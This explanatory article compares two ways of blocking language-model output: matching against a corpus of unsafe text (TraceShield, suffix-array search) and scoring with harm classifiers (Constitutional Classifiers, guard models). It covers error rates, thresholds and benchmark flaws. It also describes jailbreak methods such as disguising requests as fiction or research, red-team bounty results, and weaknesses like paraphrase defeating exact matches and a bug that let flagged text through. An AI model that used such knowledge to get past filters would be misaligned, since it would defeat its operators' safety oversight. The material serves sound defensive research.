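# Blocking AI output by matching it to known unsafe text or by scoring it with a classifier

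## How an answer comes to be blocked after it is written

The text a large language model produces in answer to a prompt is called a completion. Companies that sell access to these models usually run other software between the model and the reader, including an output filter, which checks the completion and withholds it if it breaks one of the company's rules. One kind, the matching filter, compares the completion with a collection of existing documents and blocks it when a passage appears in both. The other kind uses an output classifier, a separate trained model that takes the completion, and sometimes the prompt, and scores how likely the completion is to break a policy. The filter blocks the completion if the score is too high.

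Both methods are older than chatbots. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish systems that check whether an upload is the same as a known item from systems that sort new material into categories such as spam or hate speech. After a gunman streamed the Christchurch mosque attack on Facebook in March 2019, the company added digital fingerprints of about 800 versions of the video to a database it shared with Google, Twitter and Microsoft, so that the platforms could block further copies automatically. Matching suits that job because people were uploading the same video repeatedly. A language model generates new text for each prompt, so it is much less certain how much of its output repeats a known document.

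### Refusals and blocks

A refusal and a blocked answer can look much the same to a user. Developers train models to answer some requests with a sentence like "I can't help with that." This trained refusal is a completion like any other. In a block, the model has written something else, perhaps a full answer, and the filter keeps it from the user.

The filter that blocks an answer is separate from the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, distinguishes a refusal that the model writes, which arrives as standard text, from a classifier's intervention, which ends the response with a status code confusingly named "refusal". Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a response, it empties the field that would have held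 the text and gives the model no feedback. The separation is clearest in a failure case in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the filtering system is down, the request still completes and the customer gets the answer unfiltered.

Training can teach a model to offer a safe alternative, which a filter that only blocks cannot do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse with models trained to give the most useful answer that is still safe. On malicious prompts, the second group's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the first group's, because they offered cautions and safer alternatives instead of only declining. The nearest equivalent with a filter is described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which explains how a programmer can have a blocked request sent to a different Claude model.

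Researchers who test a model through a company's service need to distinguish the model's refusals from the system's blocks, since they may be measuring the filter. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, separates "model-level refusals" from "system-level blocks". When the closed-source models it tested gave no answer, the cause was mostly a block, especially with Google's Gemini models, whose service returned empty responses. The benchmark counts each empty response as a verdict of "harmful". This affected well under 1% of the samples, so it made little difference to the results, but the same choice could matter a lot in a test made up of dangerous requests.

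Many services show an answer to the user while the model is still generating it, so a filter may have to work on unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks the output in batches as the model produces it, with the prompt as context. OpenAI, by contrast, returns moderation scores for a streamed answer only once the whole answer is available. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes the full arrangement, in which a classifier screens the request, the model may then refuse it, and a classifier screens whatever the model has written. This section covers only the last check.

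### One completion, two checks

Suppose someone asks how to store cleaning products, and the model writes this:

> Bleach and ammonia should never be mixed, because the reaction gives off chloramine gas, which can damage the lungs. It is safer to keep the bottles in separate cupboards and to open a window if either one spills.

This is ordinary safety advice. Now run it through a matching filter.

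The filter first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A span is an unbroken run of tokens, so "gives off chloramine gas" is a span, but "bleach" plus "gas" is not, because other words stand between them. The filter then looks for the completion's spans in an unsafe corpus, a collection of documents that someone has judged harmful. Suppose the corpus contains a forum post about making poison gas at home, and the post's writer copied the second sentence above word for word from a safety leaflet. The filter finds that sentence in the post, and if the rule is to block any match of ten words or more, the user never sees the advice.

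Such a lookup is feasible even in a very large collection. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows users which passages of a model's answer occur word for word in its training data, which contains some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses an index, built in advance, that lists the text running onward from every position in the collection, in dictionary order. To find the longest match starting at a given token of the answer, the program finds where the answer from that token onward would fall in this order. The entry that shares the most opening tokens with it must be one of the two neighbours, so one lookup per starting position is enough, and the lookups can run in parallel. The program then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took about 4.5 seconds.

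Most matches from such a search are worthless because short strings of common words occur everywhere. To filter them out, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps only the spans with the smallest products, about 23 for a 458-token answer. These spans tend to be long or full of rare words. OLMoTrace displays the matches but doesn't block the answer. TraceShield, a filter that Das, Jain and Chadha present in *TRACE* (2025), applies the same kind of lookup to an unsafe corpus and withholds the completion when a match is long and rare enough.

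The lookup finds only exact matches, where the tokens are identical and in the same order. If the model had written "mixing them releases chloramine, a gas that harms the lungs", the lookup would have found no long match. Semantic matching, which turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treats two texts as matching when their numbers are close, might still have caught it.

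An output classifier takes in the whole text of the same advice and returns one or more scores, without comparing the text to any collection. A toxicity classifier, trained to detect rude, hateful or abusive language, would presumably give our polite paragraph a score near zero. A harm classifier, trained to detect content that would help someone do damage, whatever its tone, might score it higher because it names two household products that make a poisonous gas. The filter blocks text that scores above a set threshold, so if the harm classifier returns 0.35, the user gets the advice with a threshold of 0.5 but nothing with a threshold of 0.3.

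Google leaves that choice to its customers. Its filter gives a response two scores in each of four categories of harm, one for the probability that the response is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Customers can set the filter to block at low, medium or high levels. One of Google's code samples prompts the model to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer scores 0.72 for harassment, which counts as medium. The sample's strict setting blocks it, even though Google defines harassment as abuse aimed at another individual and the answer is aimed at the universe. The most lenient blocking setting would have let it through.

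### What a match and a score are evidence of

A match is evidence that the same words appear in the same order in a known unsafe document. A classifier's score estimates what kind of text the answer is, based on its similarity to examples labelled by people or other models. Matching and scoring therefore don't directly measure whether the answer is dangerous.

A match does not by itself show that an answer is harmful. One of the OLMoTrace examples is a model's harmless statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, which occurs word for word in the training data. That collection is ordinary training data, so nobody would expect a match in it to indicate harm. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer or as support for it. The problem is less obvious with an unsafe corpus. Someone judged a whole document harmful, and the filter applies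 that judgement to a single span, which may be the document's one harmless sentence, as with the bleach advice.

OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's confidence that a text contains a given kind of content, and it notes that a refusal can be flagged merely because it discusses something harmful. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. A high confidence score also doesn't mean the text would do much harm. Google scores probability and severity separately, and a text can be low on one and high on the other. Whether a passage is dangerous also depends partly on facts outside the text, such as whether the instructions work and whether the reader could have found them in a library.

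Matching filters can use numerical thresholds, just as classifiers do. Microsoft's filter for copyrighted text is triggered by more than 11 words of a song lyric or more than 200 characters of a news article, and a semantic match needs a cut-off for how similar two texts must be. Microsoft's overview even calls its detectors of known text "binary classifiers". A better way to distinguish the two methods is to check whether the block depends on a match to a particular document. If it does, the filter can supply provenance, a record of which source the text can be traced to. A classifier's score instead depends on its training examples as a whole.

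### Counting the mistakes

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake, letting harmful text through and blocking harmless text. Suppose a filter is tested on 10,000 completions, 100 of which people have labelled as harmful.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful completions | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless completions | 99 | 9,801 |

Recall is the share of harmful completions that the filter blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless completions that it blocks, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked completions that are harmful, 80 out of 179, or about 45%. Most of what the filter blocks is harmless, despite the low false positive rate, because harmful completions are rare.

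Lowering a classifier's threshold can only add blocks, so recall and the false positive rate may both rise. Shortening the span of text that a matching filter has to match has the same effect. In *Automated Content Moderation*, Chowdhury treats the choice between taking down innocent content and missing prohibited content as unavoidable for platforms, however good the tool. Because results vary with the threshold, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a figure that summarizes precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. In tests from September 2024, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.747 for advice on illicit acts.

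Companies often publish a different number, the share of all traffic that a filter flags. In the invented test, it would be 179 out of 10,000, or 1.8%. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their newest system, against 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures include correct flags, so they are not false positive rates. But if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the newest system's false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. Readers cannot estimate precision or recall from the share flagged alone.

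### Where people disagree

Some people think a filter should block a completion when it repeats text from a known unsafe source, because the block then has a specific basis. Others think it should block based on a classifier's score, because dangerous text can be new. Others would use both methods. The disagreement is about what each method misses when the wording changes, how often each blocks harmless technical text that people such as chemists, nurses and security engineers need, and what reason for a block an outsider could check.

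Running a filter like TraceShield and a current harm classifier on the same completions would settle these questions directly, but no published study appears to have done so. Das and colleagues compare TraceShield with an undefended model and with their own other defences. Google runs both kinds of check in one service, with separate status codes for responses stopped as unsafe and those stopped as possible copying, but its guide gives no error rates.

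Much of the evidence therefore comes from filters built for other purposes. Some are filters that developers run over training documents before a model learns from them. These usually judge whole documents, and no user is waiting for an answer. Others are filters against copying. Microsoft's copyright filter does not cover other harmful content, and its index of public code stops at April 2023. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that a model barred from emitting word-for-word snippets of its training data could still leak that data. A finding like this applies fairly well to unsafe text, since an exact lookup works the same way whatever the collection contains. Error rates from these filters are a poor guide, however, because they depend on which documents are in the collection and on what people ask the model to write.

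## The case for blocking text that matches a known unsafe source

Das and colleagues make the fullest argument for matching in their August 2025 paper on TraceAlign, a set of three defences that includes the TraceShield filter. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, which includes bomb-making guides and extremist forums as well as encyclopedias and news reports. Its developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Das and colleagues call this later training a "veneer" because it covers the dangerous material without removing it. When somebody disguises a request as research for a film script or a history essay, the model may not refuse, and its answer may come straight from that material. Das and colleagues therefore see an unsafe answer more as the model recalling unsafe text than as a breach of policy.

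If they are right, unsafe answers should often contain passages from existing documents, which a filter can search for. The operator can then cite the document as the reason for the block instead of relying on a guess about harm. In the paper's illustration, the search returns the source file's name, its subject, the collection it came from and the exact position of the passage. A developer could use the same record to remove the document before training the next model.

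Searching by span is useful because a dangerous answer may be mostly harmless prose around one ratio of ingredients. Comparing whole answers could miss the ratio if the model rearranged everything else. Das and colleagues prefer exact matches to semantic ones because anyone with the same index can repeat the search and get the same result.

They also point out that a polite answer can be dangerous. If someone asks how to make chloroform "for a screenplay", the answer may contain nothing rude, so a toxicity classifier would pass it, while a matching filter might recognise the instructions. This is a fair objection to toxicity classifiers but a much weaker one to harm classifiers, which do not judge text by its tone.

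### How often models repeat existing text

The argument only works if unsafe answers contain a good deal of copied text. There seems to be no general measurement of this, but there are figures for ordinary answers. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reviews three studies. In one, up to 15% of the text chat models wrote in response to ordinary prompts was in runs of at least 50 characters (about nine words) that also appeared in a large snapshot of the web. Another study prompted open models with random scraps of Wikipedia and counted only runs of at least 50 tokens, or a sentence or two. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens they generated were in runs of that length that also appeared in the training data. The third found that models' text contains fewer new sequences of five or more tokens than human writing does.

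Harmless text therefore often contains short repeats but rarely long ones. A filter that blocks nine-word matches could often block harmless text if its corpus contains ordinary sentences, but one that requires two copied sentences will rarely block anything.

Unsafe answers could well contain more copying than ordinary ones, because a recipe with exact quantities is harder to paraphrase than an opinion. Computer code also has to be exact, and it is prominent among the longest matches in the web study. But this is only a reason to expect more copying, and measuring the amount would require a random sample of unsafe answers.

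### Searching a suffix array

TraceShield takes its search method from OLMoTrace. The sorted index that both use is called a suffix array.

Take a corpus that consists of one sentence, "the cat sat on the mat". A suffix is everything from a given word to the end, so this sentence has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat sat on the mat |
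| 2 | 6 | mat |
| 3 | 4 | on the mat |
| 4 | 3 | sat on the mat |
| 5 | 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | 5 | the mat |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. The computer stores only these numbers and the original sentence, since it can read any suffix from the sentence given its starting position.

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. To find "the mat", the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether "the mat" comes before or after that entry, discards the half that can't contain it and repeats. Doubling the size of the corpus adds one step. A search takes about 30 steps for 1.3 billion tokens and about 42 for OLMoTrace's 4.6 trillion.

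Now suppose a model writes "the dog sat on the sofa". Starting from the third word, the program finds that "sat on the sofa" belongs between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat" in the list. It shares its first three words with the first entry and none with the second, so the longest match is "sat on the". Starting one word later gives "on the", which the program drops because it lies inside the longer match. "Dog" and "sofa" match nothing. The "the" at the beginning remains as a one-word match, although it is obviously useless.

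In OLMoTrace, a match also cannot run past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end partway through a word. A copied four-sentence recipe would therefore show up as at least four matches.

The speed of matching depends largely on the size of the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, gives the size of an index as seven bytes per token. At that rate OLMoTrace needs about 32 terabytes, so Liu and colleagues keep the index on disks. They calculate that each token of an answer takes 960 disk reads. Their disks manage 80,000 reads a second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 1.2 seconds. An index of 1.3 billion tokens in the same format would take up about 9 gigabytes and fit in the memory of an ordinary server, so the speed that Das and colleagues report for TraceShield, under 80 milliseconds for 100 tokens, is believable.

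### From a match to a block

Das and colleagues built TraceShield's index from 1.3 billion tokens of training text that they class as unsafe. When the model has finished an answer, the filter works through four steps:

1. It finds the spans of the answer that also occur in the index.
2. It discards any span that occurs in the index more than three times.
3. It gives each remaining span a score, the Belief Conflict Index (BCI).
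4. It blocks the answer if the highest score is above 20.

The second step is meant to remove boilerplate, such as stock phrases that appear on hundreds of web pages. Das and colleagues report that it removed 62% of the irrelevant matches on their benchmark without reducing recall. They regard a span that occurs only once as the best evidence of memorisation, because the model could hardly have learned it anywhere else.

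This rule can discard the passages a model is most likely to have memorised. Models memorise more of a text the more often it is repeated in their training data, according to the research that *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews, yet if ten forums carry the same bomb recipe, the rule throws it out. Das and colleagues themselves warn in an appendix that safety training may fail to suppress toxic passages that occur often. An early version of OLMoTrace had a similar rule, with a limit of ten occurrences. Liu and colleagues dropped it because many documents have more than ten copies in the training data, so the results would have been incomplete. An operator could address the problem by removing duplicate documents before building the index, though lightly edited copies would remain.

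### What the score measures

For a span s made up of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the formula is:

BCI(s) = −log P(t₁) − log P(t₂) − … − log P(tₘ)

P(t) is the share of tokens in the model's training data that are t. Every token adds to the score, about 3 for a common word like "the" and 12 or more for a rare technical term.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that the score may penalise harmless technical phrases too heavily, such as "lithium carbonate titration curve". They do not calculate that phrase's score, but it is easy to estimate. The estimate below uses assumed frequencies and natural logarithms, and for simplicity it treats each word as a single token.

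| Word | Assumed uses per million words | Adds to the score |
|---|---:|---:|
| lithium | 5 | 12.2 |
| carbonate | 3 | 12.7 |
| titration | 1 | 13.8 |
| curve | 30 | 10.4 |
| **Total** | | **about 49** |

A phrase from a chemistry lesson therefore scores more than twice the threshold. A phrase can also exceed the threshold without rare words. Suppose "the" makes up one word in twenty, "on" occurs 7,000 times per million words, "cat" 50 times, "sat" 30 times and "mat" 5 times. "The cat sat on the mat" then scores about 43. The word "the" repeated seven times would score 21, which also exceeds the threshold.

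Both of these harmless phrases score within the range that Das and colleagues report for dangerous ones, which runs from 36.8 to 57.5 across the 14 matched phrases in their examples of training data. The 57.5 is for an eight-token phrase from an explosives recipe, but the frequencies listed for those tokens give a total of about 64 in natural logarithms, and logarithms to base 2 or base 10 fit the published figure even less well. The answer would be blocked either way, so the error matters mainly to anyone trying to reproduce the method.

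Das and colleagues suggest dividing the score by the number of tokens so that long spans don't score highly just for being long. The averaged score doesn't separate harmful from harmless text any better. "The cat sat on the mat" averages about 7.2 per token, the same as the average they publish for the explosives phrase, although their listed frequencies give 8.0 for that phrase. "Lithium carbonate titration curve" averages 12.3. The averaged score would also need a different threshold, because a token adds 20 only if it occurs less than about twice in a billion tokens.

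At around 7 per token, a span passes the threshold of 20 at its third token. The threshold therefore mostly exempts very short matches and runs of extremely common words from blocking, and nearly all longer matches are blocked.

This is less surprising given the score's origin. It is the negative logarithm of the measure that OLMoTrace uses to decide which matches to show. Liu and colleagues adopted that measure because it led users to more relevant documents than ranking matches by length did, raising the average relevance of the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. "Relevant" meant that a document was on the same topic as the question and the answer. The measure is useful for picking out distinctive phrases, but nobody designed it to detect harm.

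The formula for the "Belief Conflict Index" contains no safety rule, although the name suggests a comparison between what the model wrote and what its safety rules require. An appendix to the TraceAlign paper uses the name for a similar comparison, a statistical distance between the model's "drifted" and "aligned" beliefs. Das and colleagues work through an example in which the distance is 2.91, which they call high. This distance must be on a different scale from the score in TraceShield, where the threshold is 20.

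### The corpus decides what is harmful

TraceShield scores only the spans it has found in its index. It would block "the cat sat on the mat" only if a document in the index contained those words. What counts as harmful therefore depends almost entirely on which documents are chosen for the index, rather than on the score. This is why the filter in the earlier example blocked the bleach-and-ammonia warning.

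Das and colleagues say little about how they chose their 1.3 billion tokens. When they traced some unsafe answers with OLMoTrace, the sources included amateur chemistry forums and survivalist archives, but the matches for an answer on money laundering came from investigative journalism and reports on financial crime. If an operator adds such reports to the unsafe corpus, the filter may block people who quote them, but without them it may miss instructions that a model draws from them.

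The judgement of what is unsafe is easier to change when it lies in the corpus, because the operator doesn't have to train a model. If a safety leaflet has got into the index by mistake, the operator can remove it, and the system stops blocking text that matched only the leaflet. When a new weapons manual starts to circulate, the operator can index it separately and search it alongside the old collection, since *Infini-gram* indexes can be combined. This seems to me a better argument for matching than the score is, though it only helps with documents that somebody has found.

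A matching filter can also work with models whose training data is secret. To block an answer, an operator needs only an unsafe corpus and a table of word frequencies, which could come from any large body of text. Das and colleagues list proprietary models as a limitation because nobody outside the company can search the training data, but that search is needed only to show where a model learned something.

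### The test of TraceShield

The evidence for TraceShield comes from the Alignment Drift Benchmark, a set of 5,200 prompts that Das and colleagues built for the purpose. It has 1,200 prompts on cybercrime and 1,000 in each of four other categories: weapons, hate, fraud, and self-harm and medical misinformation. They started with 2,500 prompts from published safety datasets and had GPT-4 rewrite each one two or three times, disguising the request as fiction, scholarship or a hypothetical case. An automated check then removed rewrites that seemed unlikely to draw out a harmful answer. They gave the remaining prompts to three models: LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and a version of GPT-NeoX-20B with safety training.

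Without a defence, 42.1% of the prompts produced an unsafe completion. With TraceShield, 14.6% did. That is a reduction of about 65%, although the paper's opening summary gives "up to 80%". The 42.1% is the average for the three models, but the paper also gives 14.6% as the result for OLMo-2 alone, so the comparison may be between an average and one model's result. This would barely change the reduction, since OLMo-2's rate without a defence was 41.8%.

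The paper gives a full breakdown for OLMo-2, including TraceAlign's other two defences. One trains the model to avoid high-scoring spans. The other, Prov-Decode, checks for such spans as the model generates text and steers it towards different words.

| Defence on OLMo-2 | Unsafe completions | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.8% | not given |
| TraceShield | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Changed training | 16.1% | 1.7% |
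| Prov-Decode | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| All three | 6.2% | 2.7% |

TraceShield only blocks finished answers, so it caught about 65% of the unsafe completions here, and the rest reached the user. If one completion in a hundred were harmful, as in the earlier invented test, a filter with these error rates would wrongly block about three completions for every one it blocked correctly.

### Problems with the test

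Das and colleagues chose their prompts in a way that favours a matching filter. They kept a prompt only if all three models answered it badly and the answers contained spans they could trace to known risky sources. This rule would have excluded a prompt that led a model to write dangerous instructions in new words. The whole argument for matching depends on how often unsafe answers repeat a source, so the benchmark cannot show whether it holds. Even with prompts selected this way, TraceShield missed about a third of the unsafe completions.

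The selection rule is also hard to reconcile with the results. If every prompt had already produced a bad answer from all three models, the undefended models should have failed on nearly all of them, yet they failed on only 41% to 44%. Some of the gap could come from chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The rule also counted answers as bad if they merely failed to refuse, and the later count of failures may have been stricter. Das and colleagues do not explain the difference, or how they decided which completions counted as unsafe.

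They also report that a second measure, the attack success rate, fell from between 74% and 77% to between 26% and 29%. The main text defines this rate as the share of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but an appendix defines it as the share of completions that "baseline classifiers" passed as safe and tracing later linked to unsafe memory. The second definition treats the trace as right whenever it disagrees with the classifier, so the bleach warning would count as a successful attack if a classifier let it through. TraceShield uses the same kind of trace to block completions, so we would expect the rate to fall.

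The paper does not name the baseline classifiers, and the test included no current harm classifier, so the results do not show whether TraceShield would beat, or add anything to, the classifiers that companies now use. Das and colleagues also set the threshold of 20 using the benchmark and some ordinary safe text, then reported their results on the same benchmark. Thresholds chosen this way tend to do worse on new prompts.

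Das and colleagues do not make clear which kind of matching produced the figures. Their main text describes an exact search, and in a Q&A they say the index supports only exact matches and a version for reworded text is in development. Yet their appendix on TraceShield describes approximate matching, which either allows small edits or uses semantic similarity. The difference matters because exact matches break easily. In code, renaming the variables is enough to split one long match into several short ones, as *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found when it tested OLMoTrace. If the 14.6% depended on semantic matching, it is not evidence for the exact, repeatable search that makes the argument attractive.

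### Later work on tracing

No one appears to have published an independent replication of TraceShield. A replication would need the unsafe index, which Das and colleagues promised to release with their other data.

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest later work, trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. It gave each of five training datasets its own tag and taught two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, to add the right tag whenever a developer put a special marker in the prompt. Both models named the correct dataset about 96% of the time. A developer could also name a dataset to suppress, and the model would refuse nearly every question related to it while answering nearly all the others. This is a trained refusal rather than a block, but both serve to withhold answers based on their source.

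Mo and colleagues compared their method with several ways of tracing an answer to its source from outside the model. For the Llama model, a standard keyword search found the right dataset 58% of the time, partly because it failed completely on one dataset with very short answers. Semantic matching reached 91%, and matching by the number of words an answer and a source shared in the same order reached 94%. A small classifier trained on the same datasets did best, at 98%. So a classifier can be good at identifying sources as well as scoring harm, at least when there are only five sources.

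The classifier and DebugLM tell a developer only which dataset an answer resembles, while a suffix-array search returns the passage itself in a document that someone can read. DebugLM also has to be built in during training, so a company could not add it to a finished model. Mo and colleagues got good results with finer divisions, including 199 tags for the authors in one dataset, but they leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

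## The case for blocking text that a classifier scores as harmful

A matching filter can only block passages that somebody has already written, found and added to the corpus. The main argument for classifiers is that a dangerous answer need not contain any of these passages. If a model works out a recipe from its general knowledge of chemistry, or translates a known one into French, the instructions may work just as well in new words. People who favour classifiers therefore want a filter to block text based on what it means and what it would enable a reader to do, whether or not the text has a source.

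In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards that Anthropic developed on this principle and explain what "enable" means. They worry about people without scientific training who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such people need accurate, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up along the way, and they usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one. General knowledge helps them little, so a filter should stop detailed instructions and allow a school chemistry lesson, even if the two use many of the same words.

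The argument also depends on classifiers handling wording that was not in their training examples. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 5,681 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), all using disguises that the researchers had kept out of the training data. A Claude model with only its own safety training refused 14% of them. With one classifier checking prompts and another checking answers, the system refused over 95%. This is good evidence that classifiers can generalise to new wording. It is weaker evidence about new dangers, because every jailbreak was an attempt to get an answer to one of ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject the training data covered.

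### From labelled examples to a score

Training starts with a large number of texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. The classifier takes in a text and produces a raw score, z, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the sigmoid function then converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is about 2.718. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. A raw score of 1.2 becomes 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 0.77, and −1.2 becomes about 0.23.

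The training program compares the classifier's score with the text's label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If a text scores 0.77 and its label is "harmful", the penalty is −ln(0.77), or about 0.26. If its label is "harmless", the correct label's probability is only 0.23, and the penalty is about 1.5. The program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over many thousands of examples. Nobody writes a rule about which words are dangerous, so the classifier relies on whatever features separated the two groups of texts. These may be the texts' meaning, but they may also be something cruder, such as the word "nuclear".

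A score of 0.77 can be read as a 77% chance that the text is harmful only if about 77 of every 100 texts with that score are harmful, which depends on the mix of texts. If half the training examples were harmful and nearly all real traffic is harmless, the scores will overstate the chance of harm. The classifier is still usable as long as harmful texts mostly score higher than harmless ones, because the operator can set the threshold by counting mistakes on a test.

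### Moving the threshold

Recall the invented test of 10,000 completions, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose the filter in that test was a classifier with a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might have given results like these:

| Threshold | Harmful completions blocked | Harmless completions blocked | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 93 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45% |
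| 0.8 | 55 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 85% |

The text that scored 0.77 gets through only at the highest threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 13 more harmful completions and blocks 396 more harmless ones. That is probably not worth it if the harmful completions are insults, but it may be if they are instructions for making nerve gas.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, they allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% for single questions and a rise of up to half a percentage point for longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful but aren't, they allowed a rise of up to 5 percentage points.

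A classifier can also have a separate threshold for each kind of harm. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to sort prompts into seven categories. Each category has its own sigmoid and a threshold of 0.5, which the operator can change without retraining. An operator could set a low threshold for weapons and a higher one for poor legal advice.

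### Toxicity classifiers, harm classifiers and guard models

Many criticisms of classifiers apply only to toxicity classifiers. The best known is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw also released a large collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with labels for categories such as insults, threats and obscenity. Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier released in 2020, was trained on Jigsaw's data.

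These tools were built in response to people abusing each other online, so their labels don't cover a polite but dangerous answer such as the chloroform recipe for a screenplay. Using one as the only check on a chatbot is therefore a mistake. In 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues still list Detoxify as a lightweight option that runs on an ordinary processor, but they note that it covers only part of a safety policy. Only one of their own seven categories is about hate speech and defamation. The others are physical harm, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful professional advice and non-violent crime.

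Some harm classifiers cover only one subject, such as chemical weapons. Others, called guard models, are language models trained to check text against a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, became the template for later guard models. The operator gives it a list of forbidden categories, a prompt and, optionally, a model's answer to that prompt. Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories involved. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and block text that scores above a chosen threshold.

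Because the list of harms is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the guard model, but the model may apply an unfamiliar category less reliably than those it learned in training. Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and an open model called WildGuard have much the same design. The guard models that da Cruz Filho and colleagues reviewed have 1 billion to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and take seconds to process each request without a graphics processor. The review treats Llama Guard 3 as the current version, although Meta had released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025.

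Guard models have different lists of harms, so it is hard to say which is best. For this reason, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could not compare most of them directly with their own classifiers.

### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented harm classifiers in commercial use. They are named after their "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. In the chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues describe, the restricted topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted topics include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier is more likely to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

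The researchers then used language models to turn the rules into training examples. They began with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It wrote questions covering all the topics, then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removed any refusals.

Next, the researchers made many variants of these examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks and combining these changes. They also had a model invent new attacks, including some that unfolded over several messages. They added harmless questions and answers collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. The classifiers caught fewer attacks when trained on less data, and generally also when trained on fewer kinds of variation. Their ability to handle new wording therefore seems to come at least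 partly from the variety of the examples.

The output classifier is a language model with an extra component that turns its internal state into a score. After every token, it produces a new score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If any score exceeds the threshold, the answer stops there. For example, an answer might open with the history of pesticides, then name a restricted chemical and start to list quantities. The scores might be 0.02 during the history, 0.2 at the chemical's name and 0.6 at the first quantity. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would stop at the first quantity, so the user would see the history but not the recipe.

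The filter can't take back what the user has already read. One high score is enough to stop an answer, so a long answer also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Since the highest score so far determines whether the answer is stopped, the training penalty would ideally depend on that score alone. Training this way from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token in each text then affects the adjustment. Sharma and colleagues began by training on every token's score and gradually shifted to the highest.

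### Testing the first version

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, by the researchers' estimate, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

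One reported attempt to get past the classifier seemed to succeed, but only because an error in the surrounding software kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Effective blocking requires software that stops the answer when text is flagged, as well as a good classifier.

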